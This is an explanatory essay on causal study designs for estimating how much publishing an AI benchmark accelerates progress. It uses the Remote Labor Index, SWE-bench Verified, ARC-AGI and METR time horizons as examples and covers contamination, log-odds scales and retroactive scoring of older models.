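# Study designs for estimating whether releasing an AI benchmark speeds progress on it

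## Why people ask whether benchmarks speed up AI, and the terms needed

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. The best score on a benchmark usually rises in the months after it is published. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because AI systems improve at most things from year to year. Another part may happen because publication lets developers see what the benchmark contains and work towards it. Separating the two is a problem of causal inference, much like estimating whether a new speed limit reduced road deaths that were already falling. The answer matters to people who build benchmarks to monitor powerful AI, because their work may make that AI arrive sooner.

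### A score that rose from 2.5% to 41.3%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in October 2025 to measure how much paid remote work AI can do. Most of the projects are real commissions that professionals had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and half of them had taken the professional 11.5 hours or more. An AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to work through many steps on its own) receives the client's brief and input files and produces a deliverable. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The best of the six agents in the first round, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six projects.

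Thirteen months later, the developer Anthropic released a new model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the model's automation rate as 41.3%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives intermediate rates of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, then 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. This update is from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that built the index with the data company Scale AI.

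These numbers alone cannot show whether publishing the index mattered. They cover what happened after October 2025, but measuring the effect also requires knowing what would have happened over the same months if nobody had published the index. A steep rise could occur whether publication had a large effect or none.

There is little evidence about progress before the index was published. Developers built the six agents in the first round without seeing the index, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the newer agents generally ranked above the older ones, so agents were already getting better at this work. But all six date from 2025, and their automation rates range from 0.8% to 2.5%, a difference of about four projects. These data are too limited to estimate a yearly rate of progress and test whether it increased.

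A different problem with the later evidence is that scores on other tests rose at the same time. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on the index rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. In Anthropic's table, scores also rose from 27.6% to 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, from 44.8% to 73.4% on a chart-reading test, and on every other test with results for both generations. This looks like general progress, meaning improvement that would have happened anyway from more computing power, better methods and better data. But it does not rule out an effect from the index, because the other tests are also benchmarks that a developer could have been working towards.

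The testers also changed their methods. For its later results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects more generous test conditions. One could count these conditions as an effect of publishing the index, since a public benchmark needs someone to keep running it well, but they change only the measurement and don't make the models more capable.

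Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because Mazeika and colleagues released only ten of the projects and kept 230 private. Developers could still read what kinds of work the index covers and train agents on similar work.

### The dispute over publishing benchmarks

Developers of a benchmark have to decide whether to publish it, delay it or keep it private, and people who worry about the risks of AI disagree about which is right. Guthmann (2026) raised this question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who work on AI risk, in a post titled *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* ("EV" is expected value: the good and bad outcomes, each weighted by its probability.) The benefits Guthmann lists include better forecasts, early warning, guidance on which defences to build, and the measuring tools that an international treaty on AI would need. The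 first drawback listed is faster AI development.

Michael Dickens, a commenter in the thread, called speeding up AI the biggest downside by far and gave two ways benchmarks could do it. They make progress more visible, which attracts investment, and they help companies learn how to build stronger systems. Another commenter, NickLaing, added that giving companies a clear target and a top spot to compete for intensifies the race between them, though he expected the speed-up to be slight. Both also doubted the benefits. Dickens pointed out that companies had released models even after finding that the models might cross the companies' own danger thresholds, and asked what benchmark result would ever make people in power act. If no result would, even a small speed-up is enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing.

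Guthmann was unsure whether benchmarks raise or reduce investment in AI. Depending on how scores move, a benchmark can build excitement about AI or dampen it, so publishing one may not speed up progress. The Remote Labor Index could conceivably have dampened excitement. Its first headline result was that the best agents failed at more than 97% of the projects, which an investor might have taken as a reason to wait.

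Defenders of publication reply that AI developers already have plenty of benchmarks. The large companies have many private tests, and any single public test covers only a small part of a field, so it is of limited use for guiding training. On this view, one more benchmark barely changes how fast the companies progress, but governments and the public learn something from it that they could not have learned otherwise.

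Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, made a fuller case along these lines when the centre's evaluation team was deciding how much to publish. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) accepts that such information can speed up AI, both by correcting investors who underrate it and by showing researchers what needs fixing. He thinks most of the effect comes from increased investment. But he argues that the people pushing hardest already know the models well, so published results mainly inform everyone else. Those people are also pushing so hard already that extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns. He adds that early investment makes later growth harder, so speeding up AI by a day now might slow it by half a day later. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

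That ratio covers more than benchmarks, since Christiano also had in mind test results and some details of how to build agents. He would presumably grant that if the harm were ten times what he supposed, the benefit would no longer exceed it, and he cites no measurement that rules this out. His point that some of the days gained are later lost makes such a measurement harder, because a study that follows scores for only a year could find a real speed-up and miss its partial reversal.

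A related defence is that pushing AI forward does little harm if somebody else would soon have done the same work. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this as a justification and asks for a much higher standard of evidence before anyone speeds up AI on purpose. The defence also depends on when somebody else would have done the work. If another team would have published an equivalent test four months later, the first release can hardly have brought progress forward by much more than four months. There is no such limit if no one else was going to build the test.

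People who want more work on AI safety often rely on the same mechanism that worries the critics. *Race to the Top* argues for safety benchmarks because they would focus resources on productive work and give researchers professional incentives to take up safety problems. It would be odd to believe this about safety but deny that it could happen with capabilities, unless one also thinks that safety research lacks good benchmarks, as *Race to the Top* maintains, and that capabilities research has plenty.

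The history of machine learning appears to support the view that benchmarks matter a great deal. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes competition for the top of public rankings as the main way machine learning has advanced. His chief example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was central to image recognition through the 2010s. Researchers used benchmarks in their daily work of building better models, often trying new designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images, and then scaling up the promising ones to ImageNet.

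Yet Hardt calls the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". The field advanced while using benchmarks, but there is no second field without them to compare it with. Hardt also reports an experiment in which researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This suggests that a different dataset would have led to the same winners, so the field may have needed a large image benchmark, but not ImageNet in particular. The result is weaker evidence about speed, because researchers invented all of those designs while ImageNet existed and thousands of people were competing on it.

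These positions rest mostly on argument, and few of the people who hold them have tried to estimate how much releasing a benchmark speeds progress, although their arguments depend on it. If publishing a test of some dangerous ability brings that ability forward by a week, the warning is probably worth it, but a year would make a strong case for delay or secrecy. Everything Guthmann, Dickens and Christiano say is compatible with either figure.

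### The terms needed

A benchmark is a set of test items, which are single questions or tasks, each with a correct answer or a marking rule. The score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that people can use this score to measure two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these particular items, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The difference matters here because publishing a benchmark could raise benchmark accuracy without changing generalized accuracy.

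A score also depends on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on earlier models. On the newer GPT-5.5, the automated judge passed 17.9% of projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. If the center had switched to the automated judge that month, the change of judge alone would have produced a jump on the chart.

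A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score, and it gives developers a position to compete for. Benchmarks and leaderboards are often released together. Scale AI, for example, presented the Remote Labor Index as both.

The remaining terms describe how developers make a model. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as worked answers to questions. Post-training is the general term for everything that follows pretraining. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that improvements increasingly focus on post-training. Developers who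 want to respond to a new benchmark often start with fine-tuning, because it is much quicker and cheaper than pretraining another base model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an estimate from the International AI Safety Report cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Newer models tend to be trained with more compute, so they would tend to beat older ones on a new test even if their developers had never heard of it.

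A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data end, or nearly end. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on Claude Opus 5, lists May 2026 for that model. Opus 5 is therefore unlikely to have been trained on questions that first appeared in July 2026. However, a model may have been trained on material from after its stated cutoff, because developers may state the cutoff for pretraining alone and use more recent material in fine-tuning.

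Contamination, also called item exposure, happens when a benchmark's questions or answers, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because people post test questions online and developers collect billions of web pages. As PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains, contamination inflates scores because the model may be recalling answers it could not have worked out. Task preparation, by contrast, is training on the same kind of task without the benchmark's own items. Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares it to a weaker student who crams for an exam and so outscores a better student who has not.

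## Defining the effect of a release

The release effect is the difference between the scores AI systems get on a benchmark after its release and the scores they would have got at the same time if it had not been released. "Release" means the date when the benchmark's description and usually its questions become public.

The standard notation for this kind of comparison comes from medicine and the social sciences. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a widely used textbook, introduce it with a patient called Zeus, who receives a new heart and dies five days later. The transplant caused his death only if he would have been alive on that day without it. Each patient therefore has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect is the difference between them. For a benchmark, write Y¹(t) for the score at time t if the builders release it, and Y⁰(t) for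 the score at time t if they do not (the superscripts are labels, not powers). Then:

release effect at time t = Y¹(t) − Y⁰(t)

Nobody can observe both terms, because once the benchmark is released, Y⁰(t) is what would have happened without the release. Medical researchers face the same problem with each patient, but they can compare averages across many treated and untreated patients. A benchmark is released only once, and every developer can hear of it at about the same time. Even a developer that ignores the benchmark is not a proper untreated case, because it may copy a method that a competitor invented to do well on the benchmark. Hernán and Robins call this interference, meaning that one individual's treatment changes another's outcome.

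A benchmark can have scores even if it is never released, because its builders could finish it, tell no one and run each new model on it. Y⁰(t) is the score they would record at time t.

If time 0 is the release date, the rise in scores since then splits into two parts:

Y¹(t) − Y(0) = [Y¹(t) − Y⁰(t)] + [Y⁰(t) − Y(0)]

The left-hand bracket is the release effect and the right-hand bracket is general progress. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose by 38.8 points in thirteen months, to 41.3%. If it would have reached 30% without the index, the release effect is 11.3 points and general progress is 27.5 points. If it would have reached 41.3% anyway, the release effect is zero. This split is valid only if the test conditions stay the same throughout, and they changed for that index.

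### Four effects that raise a score

Item exposure has been found on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the human-written fix, including line numbers. Some of this exposure would have happened without the release, because the fixes were already on public code-sharing sites and developers train on public code. Only the extra exposure, from copies of the benchmark and discussion of it, counts towards the release effect. Proving exposure also doesn't establish how large that effect is, because a model can meet a question in training and answer it no differently afterwards, as Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale*.

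Task preparation includes getting used to the answer format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models on two sets of four-option questions, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The usual scoring method treats the option that the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question as its answer. Scored this way, models trained after November 2023 did no better than older models trained with the same compute. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably just become better at multiple choice.

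An improvement in the underlying ability should also raise scores on other tests of that ability. A possible example comes from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of grid puzzles (unrelated to ARC Challenge) in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) credits that year's contest with popularising test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering it. The organisers then released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of the next contest built on the 2024 winners' test-time training. The method therefore carried over to new puzzles, but these have the same format as the old ones, so this could still be a broad kind of task preparation. Gains on reasoning tests that look nothing like grid puzzles would be better evidence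 that the underlying ability had improved.

Even then, the release may not be the cause, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.72 between the scores of 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified and their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning.

The broadest effect a release could have is to speed up AI as a whole, by attracting money and people or helping a general method spread. The usual example is the 2012 ImageNet contest, where a neural network's success in recognising photographs helped make deep learning popular. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) takes 2012 as the turning point and estimates that deep learning raised publication by 42% in computer vision and by 35% in language processing, a field that has little to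 do with photographs. These figures are shaky, because in both fields neural-network papers were already on a different trend from other papers before 2012. They also measure the effect of deep learning, not of releasing ImageNet, which had been available since 2009.

The policy dispute is about the underlying ability and the overall pace. Item exposure only inflates scores, so a large effect of this kind is a reason to improve test security but has little bearing on whether to delay publication. Whether task preparation matters to the dispute depends on the task. Practice at multiple choice doesn't concern people worried about powerful AI. But if a developer trains its agents on work like the projects in the Remote Labor Index, those agents can do more paid work, which is what critics of publication fear.

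### A release is a bundle

Some treatments are too vague to have a single effect. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gained the weight by exercising less, but not if he gained it by eating more. The effect of gaining 20 kilograms is therefore undefined until we specify how he gains them.

"Releasing a benchmark" is vague because a release usually combines public items, a public target and publicity. The items are the questions. A public target means developers know what kind of task counts and how the builders score it. Publicity includes the leaderboard and any prizes, which give developers a reason to care. If the builders hide only the items, developers still know what to aim for and still gain from a high score.

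ARC-AGI-2 shows how much of a release can remain when the scoring tasks are hidden. Its builders hid the 240 tasks used for scoring but published 400 training tasks in the same format. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) also announced $1,000,000 in prizes "to accelerate research", with a public leaderboard that updated after each submission. The contest drew 1,455 teams, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reported ARC-AGI results for their own models in 2025.

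Scores also rose rapidly in the 2024 contest, even though the test items were hidden. The best score on the 100 fully private tasks went from 33% to 55.5%, and Chollet and colleagues heard from seven startups that had shifted their priorities towards the benchmark. Researchers could also train on ARC-like tasks, including a public collection of 400,000. Comparing scores on public and hidden items would not detect these effects, since task preparation and publicity raise both scores. If the two scores are equal, item exposure probably had little effect, but the effect of the release could still be large.

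The alternative to release must be defined just as carefully. The builders might never publish the benchmark, publish it a year later, or share it privately with governments, and each choice gives a different Y⁰(t). Y⁰(t) also depends on what other teams would have released in the meantime.

### Choosing the date, the unit and the follow-up

Choosing a general study design is easier than specifying it fully. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) gave a language model 174 causal questions in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*. The model chose the right general strategy for 81% of them but got every detail of the design right for only 38%. For a benchmark release, the details most likely to change the answer are the date, the unit of analysis and the length of the follow-up.

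Many benchmarks have several plausible release dates. The preprint may come out before the data, and the leaderboard later still. ARC-AGI's tasks appeared in 2019, its first public contest ran in 2020, and the much larger ARC Prize opened in June 2024. The top score rose by only 13 points between the 2020 contest and early 2024, then by more than 22 during the five months of the 2024 contest. A study that dates the release to 2019 would therefore find years of slow progress afterwards, while one that dates it to 2024 would find a jump. SWE-bench has a similar problem, since the original came out in 2023 and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the checked subset on 13 August 2024. A study that uses the August date would include in its "before" period months when developers could already work on the original benchmark.

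The safest choice of release date is the earliest date on which developers could have acted on the benchmark, and researchers should fix it before looking at the scores. The date on which a large developer first reports a score marks when the benchmark began to matter to that company, but developers choose when to report and may wait until they have a good result. The score would then appear to jump at that date because of how the researcher chose it. Measures of adoption are better treated as separate evidence.

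The unit of analysis can be a model, a developer or the best score so far. Models provide the most data points, but models from one developer share data and methods, so twenty of them provide much less information than twenty independent cases. Developers are closer to the decision-makers, but there are few of them. The best score so far is what most people mean by progress, but it can never fall, and it tends to rise when more teams try, even if no single team improves.

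*One Capability or Many?* (2026) shows that the choice of unit can reverse a finding. It measured how much the main factor behind many benchmark scores shrinks after adjusting for each model's release date, and set a threshold in advance of a 15 percentage point drop. The drop was 24.1 points when each base model counted as one unit, but 14.9 points, just short of the threshold, when each configuration of a model counted separately.

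Follow-up has to be long enough for developers to train new models, including new base models. But a benchmark can stop being a useful measure of progress before those models arrive. About half of active benchmarks no longer separate the best models, according to research that *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* cites. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores eighteen months after releasing the benchmark. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and 59.4% of these had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model without inside knowledge of the benchmark could hardly score above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left almost no room to detect a further effect. Long follow-up also allows time for other events, such as a new training method, whose effects researchers can easily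 mistake for those of the release.

### Log-odds and months pulled forward

Percentage points are a poor scale for comparing gains from different starting scores. A common alternative is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the score as a proportion. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, since ln(0.55/0.45) is 0.20 and ln(0.50/0.50) is 0. A rise from 90% to 95% is also five points, but it halves the error rate and adds 0.75 to the log-odds.

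There is also reason to expect steadier trends on this scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In its equation, the log-odds of a score equal α(C − D), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on the benchmark respond to ability. If ability grows at a constant rate, so do the log-odds.

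Yearly gains in percentage points can grow even when ability improves at a constant pace. Suppose the log-odds rise by 1 each year, starting from −4. The score goes from 1.8% to 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and then 50%, so the yearly gain grows from about 3 points to 23. Builders often release a benchmark while models still score close to zero, so a chart in percentages will tend to bend upwards after the release even if the release had no effect.

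Log-odds have drawbacks too. They are undefined at 0% and 100%, and they exaggerate noise near those ends. On a 240-item test, one more success adds 0.16 to the log-odds at 2.5% but only 0.017 at 41%. Guessing yields a score of about 25% on four-option questions, and faulty items can put the ceiling below 100%, so a researcher may first need to rescale the score between its real floor and ceiling. The S-curve is only an approximation. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about equally well, so a finding that appears on only one of the two scales is suspect.

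The effect is more useful to policymakers when expressed as months pulled forward, which is how much earlier a score arrived than it would have without the release. Suppose the best score a year after release is 60%, and the estimate without the release is 50%. The gap in log-odds is ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.50/0.50), or 0.41. If the log-odds would have risen by 0.10 a month without the release, the release pulled the 60% score forward by about four months (0.41/0.10). At 0.20 a month, the same gap is about two months. The number of months stays constant after a one-off jump but grows if the release lastingly increases the pace of progress.

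Ho and colleagues make a similar conversion. They estimated models' abilities separately from benchmarks that large developers report and from benchmarks that they do not. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, which they describe as a sixth of a year's progress (two months), though at their average pace of 0.55 units a year it is closer to 2.6 months. The difference was not statistically significant. A figure like this also needs a label showing whether AI capability improved or only benchmark scores did, because a four-month gain from item exposure raises scores without changing what AI can do.

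### What each design compares

Each design below uses a comparison as a substitute for the missing Y⁰(t), or for the part of it that concerns one of the four effects.

| Design | Comparison | Effect it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retroactive scoring | Models built before the benchmark, in order of date | None by itself; it supplies the earlier trend, from which to project Y⁰(t) |
| Trend-break test | Level and slope of scores before and after the release date | All four effects together, if nothing else changed at that date |
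| Comparison benchmarks | Change on the released benchmark minus change on similar tests not released at that date | Item exposure, task preparation and ability gains specific to the benchmark; a faster overall pace largely cancels out |
| Matching on compute | Newer and older models with equal training compute, before and after the same fine-tuning | Task preparation |
| Fresh copy | The same models on the original test and on a new one built by the same recipe | Item exposure |
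| Hidden test | Scores on public items and on withheld items | Item exposure; the target and the publicity affect both scores |
| Measures of targeting | Benchmarks or developers with much targeting and with little | Task preparation and ability gains that grow with effort |
| Tracing research effort | Papers, teams and methods before and after a dataset or contest appears | The route to better underlying ability and a faster overall pace |
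| Controlled exposure | Models trained with chosen items and models trained without them | Item exposure |
| Randomised release | Benchmarks released early or late by lot | The combined effect on the released benchmark, minus anything that spreads to the others |

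## Scoring models that were built before the benchmark

When a benchmark is released, its builders usually have scores for only a few recent models. A before-and-after study also requires an estimate of how fast scores were rising before the release. Researchers can get one by running the benchmark on models that developers finished months or years earlier, which is called retroactive scoring. These older models make a good baseline because nobody could have built them with the benchmark in mind, although some may have been trained on its questions if those came from public sources.

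The estimate of Y⁰(t) is a projection from these earlier scores, so errors in them can greatly change the estimated release effect. Suppose the log-odds of the best score rose from −2 to −1 in the year before release. If that trend continues, the score a year after release will have log-odds of 0, or 50%. Underrating the oldest models tends to hide a release effect because it makes the earlier trend look steeper. For example, if a testing fault lowers the older score to −3, the trend looks twice as steep and the projection rises to 73%. Underrating the last models before release tends to create a false effect because it lowers the projection. If the fault instead lowers the newer score to −1.5, the projection falls to 27%, and an actual score of 50% looks like a release effect of 23 points when there was none.

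### Running the older models

This design starts with a list of models, each with its release date, knowledge cutoff and training compute. The research group Epoch AI publishes much of this information in its database of test results. According to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), each result links to the model's release date, developer and, in some cases, an estimate of its training compute.

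The study needs each model's pretraining cutoff as well as its release date, because a model can be pretrained on data from before the benchmark's publication but released after it. For example, a benchmark might be published in November 2023, and a model whose pretraining data end in mid-2023 might be released in March 2024. The model cannot have learned the questions in pretraining, but its developer had four months to fine-tune it for the benchmark. It could serve as an unexposed model in a study of pretraining data, but it doesn't belong in the "before" period of a study of the whole release effect.

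Many models on the list will no longer be available. Anyone can keep running an open-weight model, because its files are free to download. A closed model is available only through an API, an online service that the developer can shut down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it re-estimated models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model is expected to complete half the time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, it re-scored only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. Some of the others were no longer public. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some models had been too far behind the best of their time to affect the trend. METR ran the new tasks on o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4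 before OpenAI withdrew them.

Some leaderboards preserve the scores of withdrawn models. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, keeps them permanently and labels each with the version of the test used. This preserves the history of an existing benchmark, but scoring old models on a new benchmark requires access to the models themselves.

Test conditions should be the same for every model. For the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI uses the chat version of each model, a fixed prompt and the default settings. Small differences in conditions can change scores a lot. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take three points. A series that used independent results for old models and developers' own figures for new ones could therefore jump by ten points even if the new models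 were no better.

Running each task several times reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers on its score, but it takes time. METR's current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a process that takes one to two weeks or more and includes six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs per model. For open-weight models, METR also has to find a hosting company that will not keep a copy of its private tasks, since a study of old models could otherwise leak the tasks to the developers of new ones.

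Repeated runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. After METR changed its tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. A margin of error should therefore account for variation in both tasks and runs, as METR's does.

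### Faults that distort the earlier trend

A model can give the right answer and still score zero because the answer is in the wrong format. Epoch AI's grader for GPQA Diamond accepts only the word "Answer:" followed by a letter. Three models, including Yi-34B-Chat, scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. If such failures are common only among the oldest models, the trend before the release looks too steep and the release effect too small, but if they persist until the release and then disappear, the effect looks too large. Researchers can check for this by counting the answers the grader could not read and regrading them more leniently. They should also report the strict scores, because getting used to an answer format is part of task preparation and may be one of the release's effects.

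Lenient marking does not help when a model knows almost nothing. As Ho and colleagues point out, GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Guessing also hides progress. On 200 four-option questions, a model that knows no answers gets about 50 right by luck, and a model that knows eight gets about 56. But luck typically moves the count by six in either direction, so one run of each model could easily show no difference.

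Many benchmarks come out while models still score near the floor, so steady progress can seem to begin at the release. A common correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by the highest possible score minus the guessing rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for one coding benchmark and sets any negative result to zero. The correction moves the floor to zero, but it cannot recover differences lost in noise. Adding easier questions of the same kind works better. METR's tasks run from very short software actions to jobs of more than eight hours, which helps its series reach back to GPT-2.

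The models that can still be run may also be a poor sample of the models of their time. In 2023 and 2024 the strongest models were mostly closed, and closed models are the ones that become unavailable. If a study compares mainly open-weight models from before the release with the strongest models, open or closed, from after it, some of the rise in scores comes from the change of sample, and the study overestimates the effect of the release. A study can check for this by repeating the analysis with open-weight models alone, or by comparing the missing models with the surviving ones on an older benchmark that has scores for both.

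Researchers can introduce a similar bias by choosing which models to run. METR skipped weaker models, which makes sense for a study of the best score so far but would distort a study of the average model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took eight models from each half-year, chosen to cover a range of ability. A rule like this is most useful if researchers write it down before they see any scores.

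Modern test conditions can favour modern models. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds results back to it, and people usually design scaffolds around the models of the day. METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old scaffold and a new one, and the new one did not consistently favour newer models. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new scaffold, while that of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. But Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer still, did slightly worse with the new scaffold, and on the enlarged set of tasks GPT-4o and two other models scored almost the same with either.

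The evidence on token budgets is stronger. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the budget limits how many it may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models the same hacking tasks with different budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for models from the past year the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If models that can make use of long attempts come out just after a benchmark's release, a large budget will make the release look more effective than it was, and a small one may hide real progress. Running every model at several budgets shows how much the estimate depends on the budget.

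Testing all models in the same way conflicts with testing each at its best. METR tries scaffolds for each new model on a small separate set of tasks and picks a suitable one. Epoch AI's combined index takes a model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, which probably helps newer models because they have more settings. A study of release effects could report results under both uniform conditions and the best conditions found for each model. If the estimated effect appears in only one set of results, the test conditions may be responsible.

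### Questions chosen because models failed them

Many benchmark builders test candidate questions on current models and keep those the models get wrong. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects, as benchmarks filtered this way. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. The newsletter Understanding AI put the best score at 44.7% in April 2026. The starting score was probably low partly because of the filter.

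For example, suppose builders write 1,000 questions and test model A on them. A has a 70% chance of being right on each of the 500 easier questions and a 10% chance on each of the 500 harder ones. It should miss 150 of the easier questions and 450 of the harder ones, and the builders keep those 600.

| Test | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, all 1,000 candidate questions | 400 | 40% |
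| Model A, the 600 kept questions, first attempt | 0 | 0% |
| Model A, the same 600 questions, second attempt | 150 | 25% |
| Model B, equally able and released later, the same 600 questions | 150 | 25% |

Model A gets 25% on its second attempt because some of its original mistakes were bad luck, an example of regression to the mean (70% of 150 plus 10% of 450 is 150, out of 600). If the builders publish A's first score and B is released a month later, the best score appears to rise from 0% to 25%, although B is no better than A.

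Running A again removes the bad luck but may not remove the whole bias. Suppose A missed some questions because it lacked particular facts. It will miss them again, while B, which lacks different facts, will get some of them right. Builders usually filter with the newest models available, which lowers the last scores before release and so creates a false effect. The simplest protection is to leave the filter models out of the pre-release trend, along with close relatives that are likely to share their gaps. If the builders kept the rejected questions, researchers can also score every model on the full set of candidate questions.

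### How many earlier models the archives contain

Ho and colleagues list release dates for the benchmarks in Epoch AI's data and give capability estimates for 17 well-known models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Counting how many of these models came out before each benchmark gives a rough idea of how much pre-benchmark history a study could use, provided it can obtain a score for each one.

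| Benchmark | Release date in the data | Earlier models, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 5 March 2021 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 20 November 2023 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 August 2024 | 6 |
| FrontierMath | 28 February 2025 | 12 |

The two models that predate GPQA Diamond are GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which came out four months apart. Epoch AI has also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but a second version of the same model adds little to a trend. The larger counts depend on the choice of release date. Only eight of the models counted for FrontierMath existed by November 2024, when the preprint describing it came out. The count for SWE-bench Verified falls from six to two if the study starts from the original SWE-bench of 2023.

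Epoch AI's current index is much larger, with 264 models and 59 benchmarks, but it excludes models from before 2023 because there are too few scores for them. It therefore contains no models built before the release of MATH, the general-knowledge test MMLU (2020) or the school mathematics test GSM8K (2021). Studying those releases will require finding other records or running older models again.

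METR has the longest series. Its original set of tasks came out in March 2025 and has scores for 33 models, the oldest from 2019. At least 12 of the 33, from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, are newer than the tasks, so at most 21 are older. METR released a larger set in January 2026. All 14 models re-scored on it are older than that release, but they do not form a clean "before" period because about two-thirds of the tasks come from the original set.

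METR kept the series going back to 2019 by joining its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones. The doubling time for the whole period was 196 days, the same as before, though the shared early points made agreement more likely. The problem returns whenever the tasks change. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

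### Choosing a scale for the scores

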